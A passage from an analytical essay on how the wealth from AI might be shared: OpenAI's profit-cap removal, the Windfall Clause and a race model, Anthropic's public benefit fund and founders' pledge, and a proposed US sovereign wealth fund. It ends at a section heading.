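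The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after fifteen years, which requires growth of about 17 per cent a year. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that OpenAI has not published how many shares the foundation could receive. The foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025 lists $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. If those rights are the warrant, it added about a fifth to the value of the foundation's holding.

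### Lawsuits and new investors

Musk had sued in August 2024, claiming that OpenAI betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had donated about $38 million. In May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's new structure, but it was based on the filing deadline and did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors or the public.

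In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the new shares reduced the foundation's stake from 26 per cent to about 22 per cent, worth $190 billion. This fits OpenAI's testimony in May that the stake was approaching $200 billion. The stake has become more valuable, but the foundation's percentage has probably fallen and will fall again whenever OpenAI issues shares that the foundation does not buy.

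OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and by July it was discussing a 5 per cent stake for the US government. Microsoft receives part of OpenAI's revenue in addition to owning shares, and Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) describes a reported new cap on those payments. The cap benefits OpenAI's shareholders by leaving more money in the company, but the foundation gets only its percentage of that benefit.

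### Comparing the old claim with the new one

Let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for everyone with a claim on it, and let C be the total of the investors' caps. Under the old rule, the nonprofit received V − C if V was larger than C, and otherwise almost nothing. Under the new rule, the foundation receives 0.26V. The two are equal when

V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74.

If C is $1 trillion, the foundation is better off with shares up to a break-even point of about $1.35 trillion, above which the old claim was worth more.

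| Total value V | Old claim if C is $275 billion | Old claim if C is $1 trillion | New claim (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0 | 0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $225 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $975 billion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99.7 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

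The nonprofit gave up its claim to most of the returns from an enormous success in exchange for a larger share of the returns from a modest one. This is a poor exchange if the aim is to share the wealth from AGI, because that wealth falls in the bottom rows of the table, where the nonprofit's old claim approaches 100 per cent and its new one stays at 26 per cent. It might suit a charity that needs to pay for medical research next year.

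The warrant could narrow the gap, but probably not by much. If the company were worth $10 trillion and C were $1 trillion, the warrant would have to give the foundation another 64 per cent of the company to close it. New share issues would widen the gap by diluting the foundation's stake. If that stake fell to 22 per cent, the foundation would get $2.2 trillion.

The formula also leaves out when the nonprofit would be paid. The old company could have reinvested its profits for decades without paying the nonprofit anything, while the caps rose by 20 per cent a year and new investors negotiated their own caps. The foundation can sell shares or borrow against them now.

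The largest omission is that V may depend on the structure. Suppose that with the cap, OpenAI had a 10 per cent chance of producing $10 trillion and would otherwise produce $300 billion. With C at $1 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim was worth $900 billion on average. At the same odds, the new claim is worth $330 billion. For the foundation to break even on the exchange, removing the cap would have to raise the chance of the $10 trillion outcome to about 33 per cent.

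### OpenAI's defence and its critics

OpenAI's defenders could argue that removing the cap did raise its chances of success that much. Rivals such as Anthropic have no cap, so investors who disliked OpenAI's terms could invest in them instead. If OpenAI had kept the cap, it might have had to return $26.6 billion, and it would have struggled to raise the $122 billion that followed. If it had then run out of money, nearly all of the company would have been worth less than a quarter of a successful OpenAI.

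In *Built to benefit everyone*, the official case for the arrangement, OpenAI's board chair Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives" and that its stake will grow with the company. The nonprofit has committed $25 billion, initially for curing diseases and for making society more resilient to AI's dangers. The board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. At the trial, when Musk's lawyer brought up the $92 billion, Nadella defended Microsoft's part in the arrangement by pointing to the risk it had taken, saying the return could as easily have been zero or negative.

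Nadella's point supports the return Microsoft agreed to when it invested, but not removing the limit afterwards. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 under a $20 billion cap, and removing that cap in 2025 could not attract money OpenAI already had. OpenAI's need for new capital is a good reason to offer new investors uncapped shares, but the company could in principle have kept the caps on old investments, with the excess still going to the nonprofit. Two kinds of stock would have complicated a listing, and OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. Removing the old caps may therefore have been unavoidable, but in that case OpenAI did it to get Microsoft's agreement, which is the kind of necessity Cohen objected to.

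Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* makes the harshest criticism of the price, arguing that the nonprofit already held most of the rights to future profit in a company worth well over $500 billion and gave up much of this for a minority stake. The table supports him if C was close to $275 billion, since the nonprofit's claim would then have been $225 billion out of $500 billion, and far more if OpenAI became much more valuable. If C was $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing at a value of $500 billion, but its chance of a much larger payout would still have been worth a lot. Calling the exchange theft also implies that the nonprofit did not validly agree to it, which no court has found.

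Other critics thought no price could justify selling the nonprofit's control over a company that might build AGI. They made this argument in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter from former OpenAI employees, Nobel laureates and civil society leaders. They partly succeeded, because the foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation holds these powers through a special class of stock, so it would keep control even if it sold its other shares.

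The value of the foundation's control over the company depends on who exercises it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported in January that the foundation and the company shared all but one of their board members. Altman sits on both boards. A director who wants the foundation to insist on a costly safety measure will usually also have to consider how it would affect the company.

The foundation's wealth does not guarantee much spending either. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.02 per cent of its year-end assets. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is legally a public charity and has no such minimum. Its grants in 2025 are weak evidence of what it will do, because it received its shares only that October and has since hired staff. However, GeekWire reported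 that Nadella said at the trial he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026.

### Promises made before the money arrives

When OpenAI promised in 2019 to give away everything above the caps, it had about 100 employees and no commercial products, so it was giving up very little. Keeping the promise meant giving up much more once profits large enough to reach the caps began to look possible. Investors then had the most to gain from removing the caps, and OpenAI needed their money. Any promise to share future wealth is likely to face this pressure as the wealth becomes more likely, even if the people who made it were sincere.

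OpenAI had also left itself room to change the cap. In 2019 it described its commitment to the mission as both legal and personal, but it also wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". OpenAI treated the cap as part of the implementation, though a reader could easily have taken it for part of the mission.

The early investors could legitimately expect no more than the capped returns they had agreed to, so keeping the caps would not have wronged them. The nonprofit had a stronger claim to profits above the caps, which it held for the benefit of humanity. But its board could agree to change the terms, and the people it was supposed to benefit had no vote and, in most cases, no right to sue.

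The attorneys general had the legal power to stop the deal, and the public kept the most where they used that power. They preserved the nonprofit's control of the company, which OpenAI had planned to end, but not the profit cap. California's approval also came with binding conditions, and by July 2026 the state's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, according to Bracy.

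OpenAI could have made a stronger promise by giving the right to all profits above the caps to an independent charity, with its own directors and no need to raise money for OpenAI. Investors who wanted those profits would then have had to buy the right from the charity, which could have refused to sell. Some might not have invested on those terms, and OpenAI would have learned in 2019 how much funding it had to give up to make the promise.

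## Pledging profits in advance: the Windfall Clause and founders' pledges

OpenAI could drop its profit cap because the charity that stood to gain agreed to the change. A promise is harder to undo if it is a contract with an outside party that can sue. The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract of this kind, in which an AI firm promises to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to Nick Bostrom, who also proposed the common good principle. *The Windfall Clause*, by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), turned it into a detailed plan. OpenAI provided some of their funding.

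### How the clause would work

The procedure has four steps:

1. A firm that builds or uses AI signs voluntarily, ideally before it has a clear prospect of enormous profits. The other party to the contract is a *distributor*, the body that will receive the money.
2. Each year, the firm adds up its profits before income tax, including those of its subsidiaries, and divides them by gross world product, using an estimate from a body such as the World Bank.
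3. The firm applies a higher rate to each successive slice of profit, as with income tax brackets.
4. The firm pays the distributor, which spends the money or passes it on.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest the rates below as an illustration. The last column applies them to a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly today's size.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on that slice | Slice in a $120 trillion economy |
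|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | First $120 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | Next $1.08 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | Next $10.8 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Everything above $12 trillion |

*The Windfall Clause* defines a windfall as profits above 1 per cent of gross world product, and reports that no firm had ever earned one. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 per cent, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket. The 1 per cent rate is similar to what large US companies already give to charity, and the 20 per cent rate is slightly below a typical corporate tax rate. Small early payments would get the firm used to paying and make it harder to argue later that it never meant the promise seriously.

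*The Windfall Clause* uses as its main example a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion. The second case here is a firm that earns 10 per cent of that total, or $26.8 trillion.

| Slice of profit | Rate | Owed on $5 trillion | Owed on $26.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Next $2.412 trillion | 1% | $24 billion | $24 billion |
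| The rest | 20% | $464 billion | $4,824 billion |
| **Total** | | **$488 billion** | **$4,848 billion** |
| **Share of profit** | | **9.8%** | **18.1%** |

The smaller firm keeps about 90 per cent of its profit before tax, and the larger one about 82 per cent. Even a firm whose profit equalled half of everything the world produced would give away only 44 per cent of it. Divided equally among 8 billion people, the $488 billion comes to $61 each a year, and the $4.8 trillion to $606.

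O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to find the projects that do the most good. A Windfall Trust would hold the money for everyone alive, in equal shares. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to use AI on goals that governments have already agreed on, such as ending hunger. The Wellbeing fund's experts would probably spend most of the money in poor countries, while the trust would give a Norwegian the same amount as a Malawian.

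### Fortunes below the threshold

The brackets apply to each firm's profits separately, so they work badly if several firms share the profits. In a $120 trillion economy, a single firm with profits of $6 trillion would owe $971 billion. Five firms with profits of $1.2 trillion each would together owe $54 billion, about an eighteenth as much, although their shareholders would collectively be just as rich. The leading laboratories have been close together so far, which makes shared profits at least as plausible as a single dominant firm.

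The Windfall Clause would collect very little in one future that Dario Amodei considers dangerously unequal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines AI companies, chipmakers and businesses that use AI taking in about $3 trillion of revenue a year, with a combined value of about $30 trillion and some personal fortunes well into the trillions. If three companies took all the revenue and half of it were profit, each would earn $500 billion a year and owe $3.8 billion, less than 1 per cent of its profit.

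Lower thresholds would help, and O'Keefe and colleagues present their figures only as a starting point. They also suggest basing payments on a firm's market value, which is harder to keep artificially low without upsetting shareholders. But a firm might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

### Which reasons support the split

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI could leave many people unable to find work through no fault of their own, and that a dollar does more for a poor person than for a shareholder. They also argue that sharing the money might prevent unrest while the economy changes, and that a public promise would encourage other firms to behave well. They add that humanity will have borne the risks of developing AI, and that the public helped pay for it by funding basic research and educating engineers. They do not claim that a firm deserves to keep 90 per cent, and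 none of their reasons for sharing supports a share of 20 per cent rather than 5 or 70.

The contribution principle could support keeping 90 per cent under some assumptions. In the earlier Shapley example, an irreplaceable laboratory that needed very little of the available data got 91 per cent of the product. It is harder to explain why the rate should rise with profit. If a firm deserves 90 per cent of $5 trillion because of what it contributed, it would seem to deserve 90 per cent of $26.8 trillion too. The best justification is that very large profits probably contain more income that the firm did not create, such as lost wages and the gains from having no competitors. On Mulligan's view that nobody deserves economic rent, even a top rate of 50 per cent would be far too low.

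The brackets also don't match what a firm would owe as compensation for risk. A payment of $488 billion a year forever is worth about $9.8 trillion at 5 per cent interest. At the earlier price of $80 trillion per percentage point, that would compensate for about 0.12 percentage points of added extinction risk. A firm that imposed ten times that risk and then earned only an ordinary profit would pay nothing under the clause.

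The brackets fit the earlier insurance argument best, since a firm gives up part of a fortune it probably won't get in return for a share of the benefits if someone else wins. The pledge doesn't settle who deserves the money, but it creates a legitimate expectation. The distributor would be entitled to the payments, and anyone who bought shares after the signing would have known about them.

### The price of signing early

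A firm gives up little by promising part of a fortune it is unlikely to earn. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. Discounting future payments by 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting; the usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion. Either figure is small for a large company. Gilead Sciences, the biggest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in cash that year alone.

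Signing would cost a leading laboratory much more now. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of earning 2 per cent of a $120 trillion world economy every year, starting in ten years. If it did, it would owe $251 billion a year. At the same discount rate, the expected cost of signing is about $106 billion, roughly a hundred times the corrected 2019 figure and 5 per cent of Anthropic's $2.2 trillion value.

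The 10 per cent is only an assumption, and share prices do not confirm it. At a 5 per cent return, a company that earned $110 billion a year forever would be worth $2.2 trillion and owe nothing under the brackets. Investors can therefore expect Anthropic to become one of the world's most profitable companies without expecting a windfall in O'Keefe's sense.

The benefits of signing may have grown too. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that a firm could gain goodwill, attract idealistic staff and make governments less likely to seize its profits. Protection from seizure mattered little to a small laboratory in 2020, but it matters more now that a senator has proposed taking half of the largest AI companies' shares and most Americans polled supported a similar plan.

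#### Stock options and Delaware law

Directors of a US company must act in its interests, so a shareholder might sue to stop them from giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge a grant of stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy its shares, in a year when the company had been worth only $100 million. He used them in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3 billion before tax, but the options were worth much less when the board granted them. In an earlier, shorter paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) calculate his gain from 120 million shares bought at six cents each.

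The legal analysis of the Windfall Clause concentrates on Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors' business judgement, but they expect charitable gifts to be reasonable in size. As a rough guide, they use a tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of taxable income. In the one case on this point, a court approved a gift that the two sides valued at between 7 and 17 per cent of the company's net income.

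An expected cost of $649 million would probably pass this test at a large company, but $106 billion is more than Anthropic's yearly revenue of about $81 billion. The comparison with stock options also becomes less helpful, because a board that granted options on a fixed share of Anthropic today would be giving away something clearly worth billions.

Unlike ordinary companies, Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) explain in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*. Their directors can therefore defend a large gift as part of the company's purpose, and they can ask shareholders to approve it.

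Signing early also limits later lawsuits. As O'Keefe and colleagues read Delaware law, shareholders would have about three years from the signing to challenge the contract, and later payments would not restart that period. A shareholder who first objected in 2060, when the payments became costly, would almost certainly be too late.

### A model of firms in a race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether competing firms would want to sign the clause. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, funded the work. The paper starts from an existing model in which each firm has a certain capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

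The leader's level of safety depends on its lead and on how badly firms want to beat each other, which the model represents as *enmity*. Enmity is 0.5 if losing to a rival is half as bad as a disaster. When every firm knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

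Now suppose all the firms have promised to donate a share p of the winner's prize. Let d measure how much they dislike the donation on the same scale as enmity, so that d is 0 if they value the donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it seems as bad as a disaster. Winning matters less because the loser also gets some value from the donated part. Enmity e falls to

e × (1 − p) / (1 − p × d).

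The table applies this formula to the same race, with d = 0.2. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything, and a disaster gives a payoff of 0.

| Share pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's average payoff | Rival's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9.8% | 43% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65.2% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The leader more than doubles its own payoff by pledging about two thirds of the prize, because a fortune is useless to it after a disaster. But a pledge of 9.8 per cent, the share owed in the $5 trillion example, barely changes the risk of disaster. To work as a safety measure, the clause would therefore need much higher rates than O'Keefe and colleagues suggested.

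Bova and colleagues also considered firms that sign before they know who is ahead. In their main example, two firms have enmity of 0.5 and each can have any capability from 0 to 2. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster averages 23 per cent and each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58. If they pledge the whole prize, neither has a reason to cut corners, and each expects a payoff of 1 − d. They are therefore better off signing if d is at most about 0.4. With more rivals or a closer race, they would sign even if they disliked the donation more.

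Bova and colleagues found that a leader that knows it is ahead usually prefers the pledge to no pledge, though it would like to negotiate a smaller one. Whenever d is 0.5 or less, a pledge of some size makes every firm better off, unless the leader is already perfectly safe. The researchers conclude that firms would have little reason to abandon an early promise in the middle of the race.

This result covers only the time before somebody wins. After a safe victory, the winner in the last row of the table could raise its payoff from 0.87 to 1 by refusing to pay. If its rivals expect that, the pledge will not make them more careful. The model assumes that courts or something else will enforce the pledge, and this assumption needs the most explanation.

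Bova and colleagues also assume one winner and a disaster that hurts every firm equally. Their pledge takes effect only after every competitor has signed, so firms need not wait for others to go first, but any firm can block it. Two firms might agree, but a few American laboratories and dozens of Chinese ones probably would not.

### Loopholes, enforcement and rivals

A firm could try to escape the clause by moving profits to a subsidiary, but the contract can count the profits of the whole group. It could try to pay the money out as dividends first, but company law generally forbids dividends that leave it unable to meet its debts. It could also sell its AI to a firm that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so the distributor would get its share of that. If the AI was worth $9 trillion to the firm, its shareholders would lose by selling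 it for less.

The clause binds only the firm, and people can leave a firm more easily than assets can. Its best researchers could resign and start another, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. A firm can also keep its reported profit low for years by spending heavily on research while its shares rise in value. O'Keefe and colleagues keep every rate below 100 per cent so that an extra dollar of profit always leaves the firm with more money. This removes the reason for wasteful spending, which they mention as a danger, but the firm still has a reason to delay payment.

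Enforcement is a more serious problem. A firm that earned several per cent of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth, and could hire the best lawyers, lobby to change the law or refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts in stable countries, making the firm pay the distributor's legal costs and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They admit the clause cannot work if the rule of law breaks down. A less dramatic danger, as with OpenAI's nonprofit, is that a friendly distributor might agree to accept less, so outsiders would need the right to sue it if it gave up money without good reason.

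Investors might also prefer competitors that have not signed. The more responsible firms would then have less money for chips, and a less responsible firm would be more likely to win the race to AGI. O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the distributor in non-voting shares and letting the firm sell new shares that rank ahead of them. New investors would then lose little, but the distributor would lose whatever they were paid. A firm could weaken its promise this way every time it needed money.

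Another objection is that private individuals would decide how to spend what might be the largest fund in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues want the public to have a voice, perhaps by electing some of the people who run the distributor. They leave open who should control the AI itself. A company that gave away half its profits could still decide what its systems may do and which governments may use them.

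Companies can also use generosity to avoid public control. The Belgian company Union Minière earned huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits. The Congolese people had no say in the offer or the refusal.

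### What has happened since 2020

No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they exist to benefit humanity, as Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. None of those statements gives an outside body a right to a definite sum.

The Windfall Trust began as an attempt to create one of the distributors. The Future of Life Institute describes the original idea as a fund in which everyone on Earth would have a share from birth. The project became a separate nonprofit, and in *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, made the case for a global dividend from AI wealth. The trust has since turned mainly to advising governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator", and Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*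 promises tools to help governments assess economic risks and design responses.

In July 2026 it brought 46 people from AI laboratories, unions and other organisations to a workshop in Washington, which Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes. They worked through two very different futures and looked for steps that would make sense in both. This planning may well be more useful than an empty fund, but it does not commit any of the laboratories to pay.

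Anthropic came closer in October 2026, a month before its shares began trading, when *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approved. At a valuation of $2.2 trillion, those shares would be worth about $110 billion. Anthropic would currently owe nothing under the Windfall Clause, because payments begin at $120 billion in profit and even its revenue is below that.

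The board may also, at its discretion, add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. How much the fund could hold depends on how those rises are counted. If the value rises tenfold and each step is half of the original baseline, there are 18 steps and the fund could hold 41 per cent. If each step is a 50 per cent rise on the one before, there are only five and the fund could hold 15 per cent.

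The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the shares until the fund gives them away. This structure lets the fund pay people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs, in ways an ordinary US charity could not. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the fund has no minimum yearly payout, and it can disclose less than a charity. Pollard and Grantham-Philips quote the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf, who said the announcement reflected "more of an intention to do things in the future". Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations, and in October it promised more details about who would run the fund.

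### The Anthropic founders' pledge

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company had agreed to match their donations. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each founder was then worth $3.7 billion, which made the founders' pledge worth about $21 billion. Each founder now holds about $29 billion, so the pledge is worth about $162 billion and would leave each of them with $5.8 billion.

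The pledge is much larger than anything the Windfall Clause would require today, but it covers only the founders' 9 per cent of the company. Eighty per cent of that is about 7 per cent of Anthropic. The company says roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good, counting the new fund. Employees' donations and the company's matching gifts presumably make up most of the remaining 8 per cent. Outside investors have promised nothing, although they own most of the company.

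| | Windfall Clause | Anthropic's fund | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A rising part of yearly profit | 5% of shares, perhaps more later | 80% of seven people's wealth |
| Value at present | Nothing | About $110 billion | About $162 billion |
| Who chooses the recipients | A separate distributor | Anthropic | The founders |
| Legally binding | Yes, if a firm signed | Not on the board's later additions | No |

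Amodei's statement gives no deadline and names no recipients. A founder could keep the promise by giving $23 billion to malaria research next year, or by bequeathing it to a foundation run by his or her children. If the shares lost most of their value in the meantime, giving away 80 per cent of what remained would still keep the promise. Other founders have accepted stricter terms. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth, with the Founders Pledge, which commits entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares.

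The pledge also doesn't require the founders to give up their majority of the shareholder votes, although Amodei himself wrote that people leading the AI boom should be "willing to give away both their wealth and their power".

Whether the pledge is generous depends on whose money it is. Amodei praised Gilded Age industrialists such as Rockefeller and Carnegie for feeling that society had contributed enormously to their success and that they needed to give back. If founders feel grateful but owe nothing, they may give to whatever they like and deserve thanks for it. But if society has a claim to part of the money because of its contributions or the risks it bore, then paying that part is settling a debt, and debtors usually cannot choose whom to repay. A founder who owed money to everyone on Earth could not repay it by funding a university.

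The founders could make their promise binding without a new law. American courts often enforce promises to charities, though California and New York require evidence that somebody acted on the promise, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. No charity could sue now, because the founders have not publicly promised the money to a particular recipient. If they named an independent recipient, put the amount and date in writing, and let the recipient start hiring staff because of the promise, it would have a good chance of making them pay.

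## Taking public shares or taxes from AI companies

Governments can collect part of the wealth from AI whether or not its owners want to give it away. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the shares of the largest American AI companies. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 per cent of its shares. Other proposals would tax the companies' earnings instead, and one would make it as hard as possible for any government to take their shares.

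### A tax paid in shares

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent of equity, paid in shares, on companies that sell at least $200 million a year of AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. The tax would be due 90 days after the bill became law. By then, companies with other businesses would have to split them off, so that the public owned part of the AI business only. Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. Half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI are together worth about $1.7 trillion at their latest valuations, so most of the fund would have to come from other companies.

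The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American if all of it were paid in cash, although the bill also allows spending on health care, education and housing.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed collecting the tax in shares. Governments nearly always collect taxes in cash, but in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect one in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the beds of Chesapeake Bay. A cash tax on this scale would be impossible, because Anthropic would owe $1.1 trillion and takes in about $81 billion a year. Under their proposal, the company issues new shares and gives them to the fund, so it keeps its cash and can go on buying chips.

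The existing shareholders pay instead. To give the public half of the company, Anthropic would have to issue 18 billion new shares on top of the existing 18 billion. (Issuing 9 billion would give the public only a third.) If the company's total value stayed the same, each founder's stake would fall from $29 billion to $14.5 billion.

If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell a twentieth of its shares every year to pay out $350 billion, and its stake would shrink from 50 per cent to 30 per cent after ten years and 18 per cent after twenty. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence. That seems true for a few years, but not if the fund had to pay out this much every year permanently.

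### Humanity's knowledge and America's dividend

Sanders bases the bill on the collective inheritance argument. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, he says that the foundation of AI is "the collective knowledge of humanity". But the bill would pay only Americans. The $350 billion would come to about $43 each if it were divided among all 8.2 billion people in the world.

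Sanders could reply that Americans wrote more than their share of the training text. If they wrote a third of it, they would have a claim to about $340 each per year and everyone else to about $30 each. Two thirds of the money would still go abroad.

There are better reasons for paying only Americans. American courts protect these companies' property, American workers may lose their jobs, and Congress answers to American voters. These reasons don't depend on where the models' knowledge came from, so they would still hold if the models had learned only from licensed text.

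People outside the countries that lead in AI have a lot at stake in how its profits are shared. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, observe that it makes no difference to inequality within one of these other countries whether the profits go to foreign shareholders or to an autonomous AI. An American public fund would not change the effect on inequality there.

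### Changing the terms after people have invested

The tax takes half from every shareholder, however they got their shares. Someone who bought Anthropic stock at $83 in November would be left with about $61 per share at early December's price of $122, about a quarter less than they paid. That buyer gained very little from humanity's knowledge, because the price already included its value. That value went to the sellers, and the founders, who each sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, would keep all of their proceeds.

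Investors will also object that the government is changing the terms after they invested. Nobody promised that taxes would stay the same, and anyone who bought after 18 June could have read the bill. But people reasonably expect some limit on what one new tax can take, and a levy of half the shares in a few companies is closer to confiscation than a higher tax on profits is. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so a court might have to decide whether the levy is really a tax. The example of a tax paid in oyster shells doesn't settle that question, because the shells carried no votes in a company.

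In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that a surprise tax on existing wealth does not discourage the investment that produced it, because that investment has already happened. In theory, this makes it better than a continuing tax on the ordinary return to capital. In practice, they think fear of expropriation rules it out, because a government that has done it once may do it again. If new investors see a 50 per cent chance that a later Congress will take another half, they will expect to keep an average of 75 per cent of what they earn, so they will want returns a third higher before they invest.

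Under the tax, a start-up that is still small would owe half its equity once its AI sales reached $200 million a year. Its investors would have known this from the beginning, so they could not complain of broken promises, but the company would have to do twice as well to give them the same return. In the earlier example, an investor facing 1-in-50 odds needed 64 times the money over five years. If half the shares go to the fund, that becomes 128 times.

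The threshold makes this worse. If a company worth $4 billion has $199 million of sales, selling another $1 million would cost its owners $2 billion, so it might turn customers away. A tax that rose gradually with sales would avoid this, and the case for public ownership doesn't require a sudden jump.

Some companies might leave the country, but the bill would still tax them if their managers stayed in the United States or if most of their shareholders were the same as before. Customers who bought more than $25 million of AI services would have to report the purchases to the tax authorities. These rules would probably keep Anthropic and OpenAI subject to the tax, since their staff and data centres are hard to move. They would be less effective against founders who start their next company in another country.

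### Who would control the votes

Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a list Congress provides, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

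Those goals will conflict. If delaying a dangerous model cut the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, the fund would lose $700 billion and each American would lose about $100 a year. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the plan gives the government both great control over the companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. The bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could use other money, and voters who relied on the payments might ask it to. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook the civic benefits of those stakes.

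The best argument for giving the public votes in AI companies may be about power rather than desert. In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal (2024) considers the claim that developers enclosed a data commons, much as landowners once fenced off common fields, and should therefore share the value fairly. He also asks whether collective ownership would be a good way to counteract the concentration of control over AI in a few large companies. The argument about power avoids most of the difficulties of tracing contributions, because a company can have too much power even if it built everything itself.

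But the argument about power applies to governments too. Several separate groups now control the leading laboratories, whereas under the bill one commission would hold about half the votes in all of them. The commission could stop American companies from racing each other, which might make everyone safer, and Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But a president who gained control of the commission would also gain control of the whole industry. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, and argue that a law would protect companies better than the present arrangement, in which the executive branch could suddenly force Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. They are right that the government already has great power over AI companies, but that is also a reason to doubt that it needs half their shares.

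### OpenAI's 5 per cent

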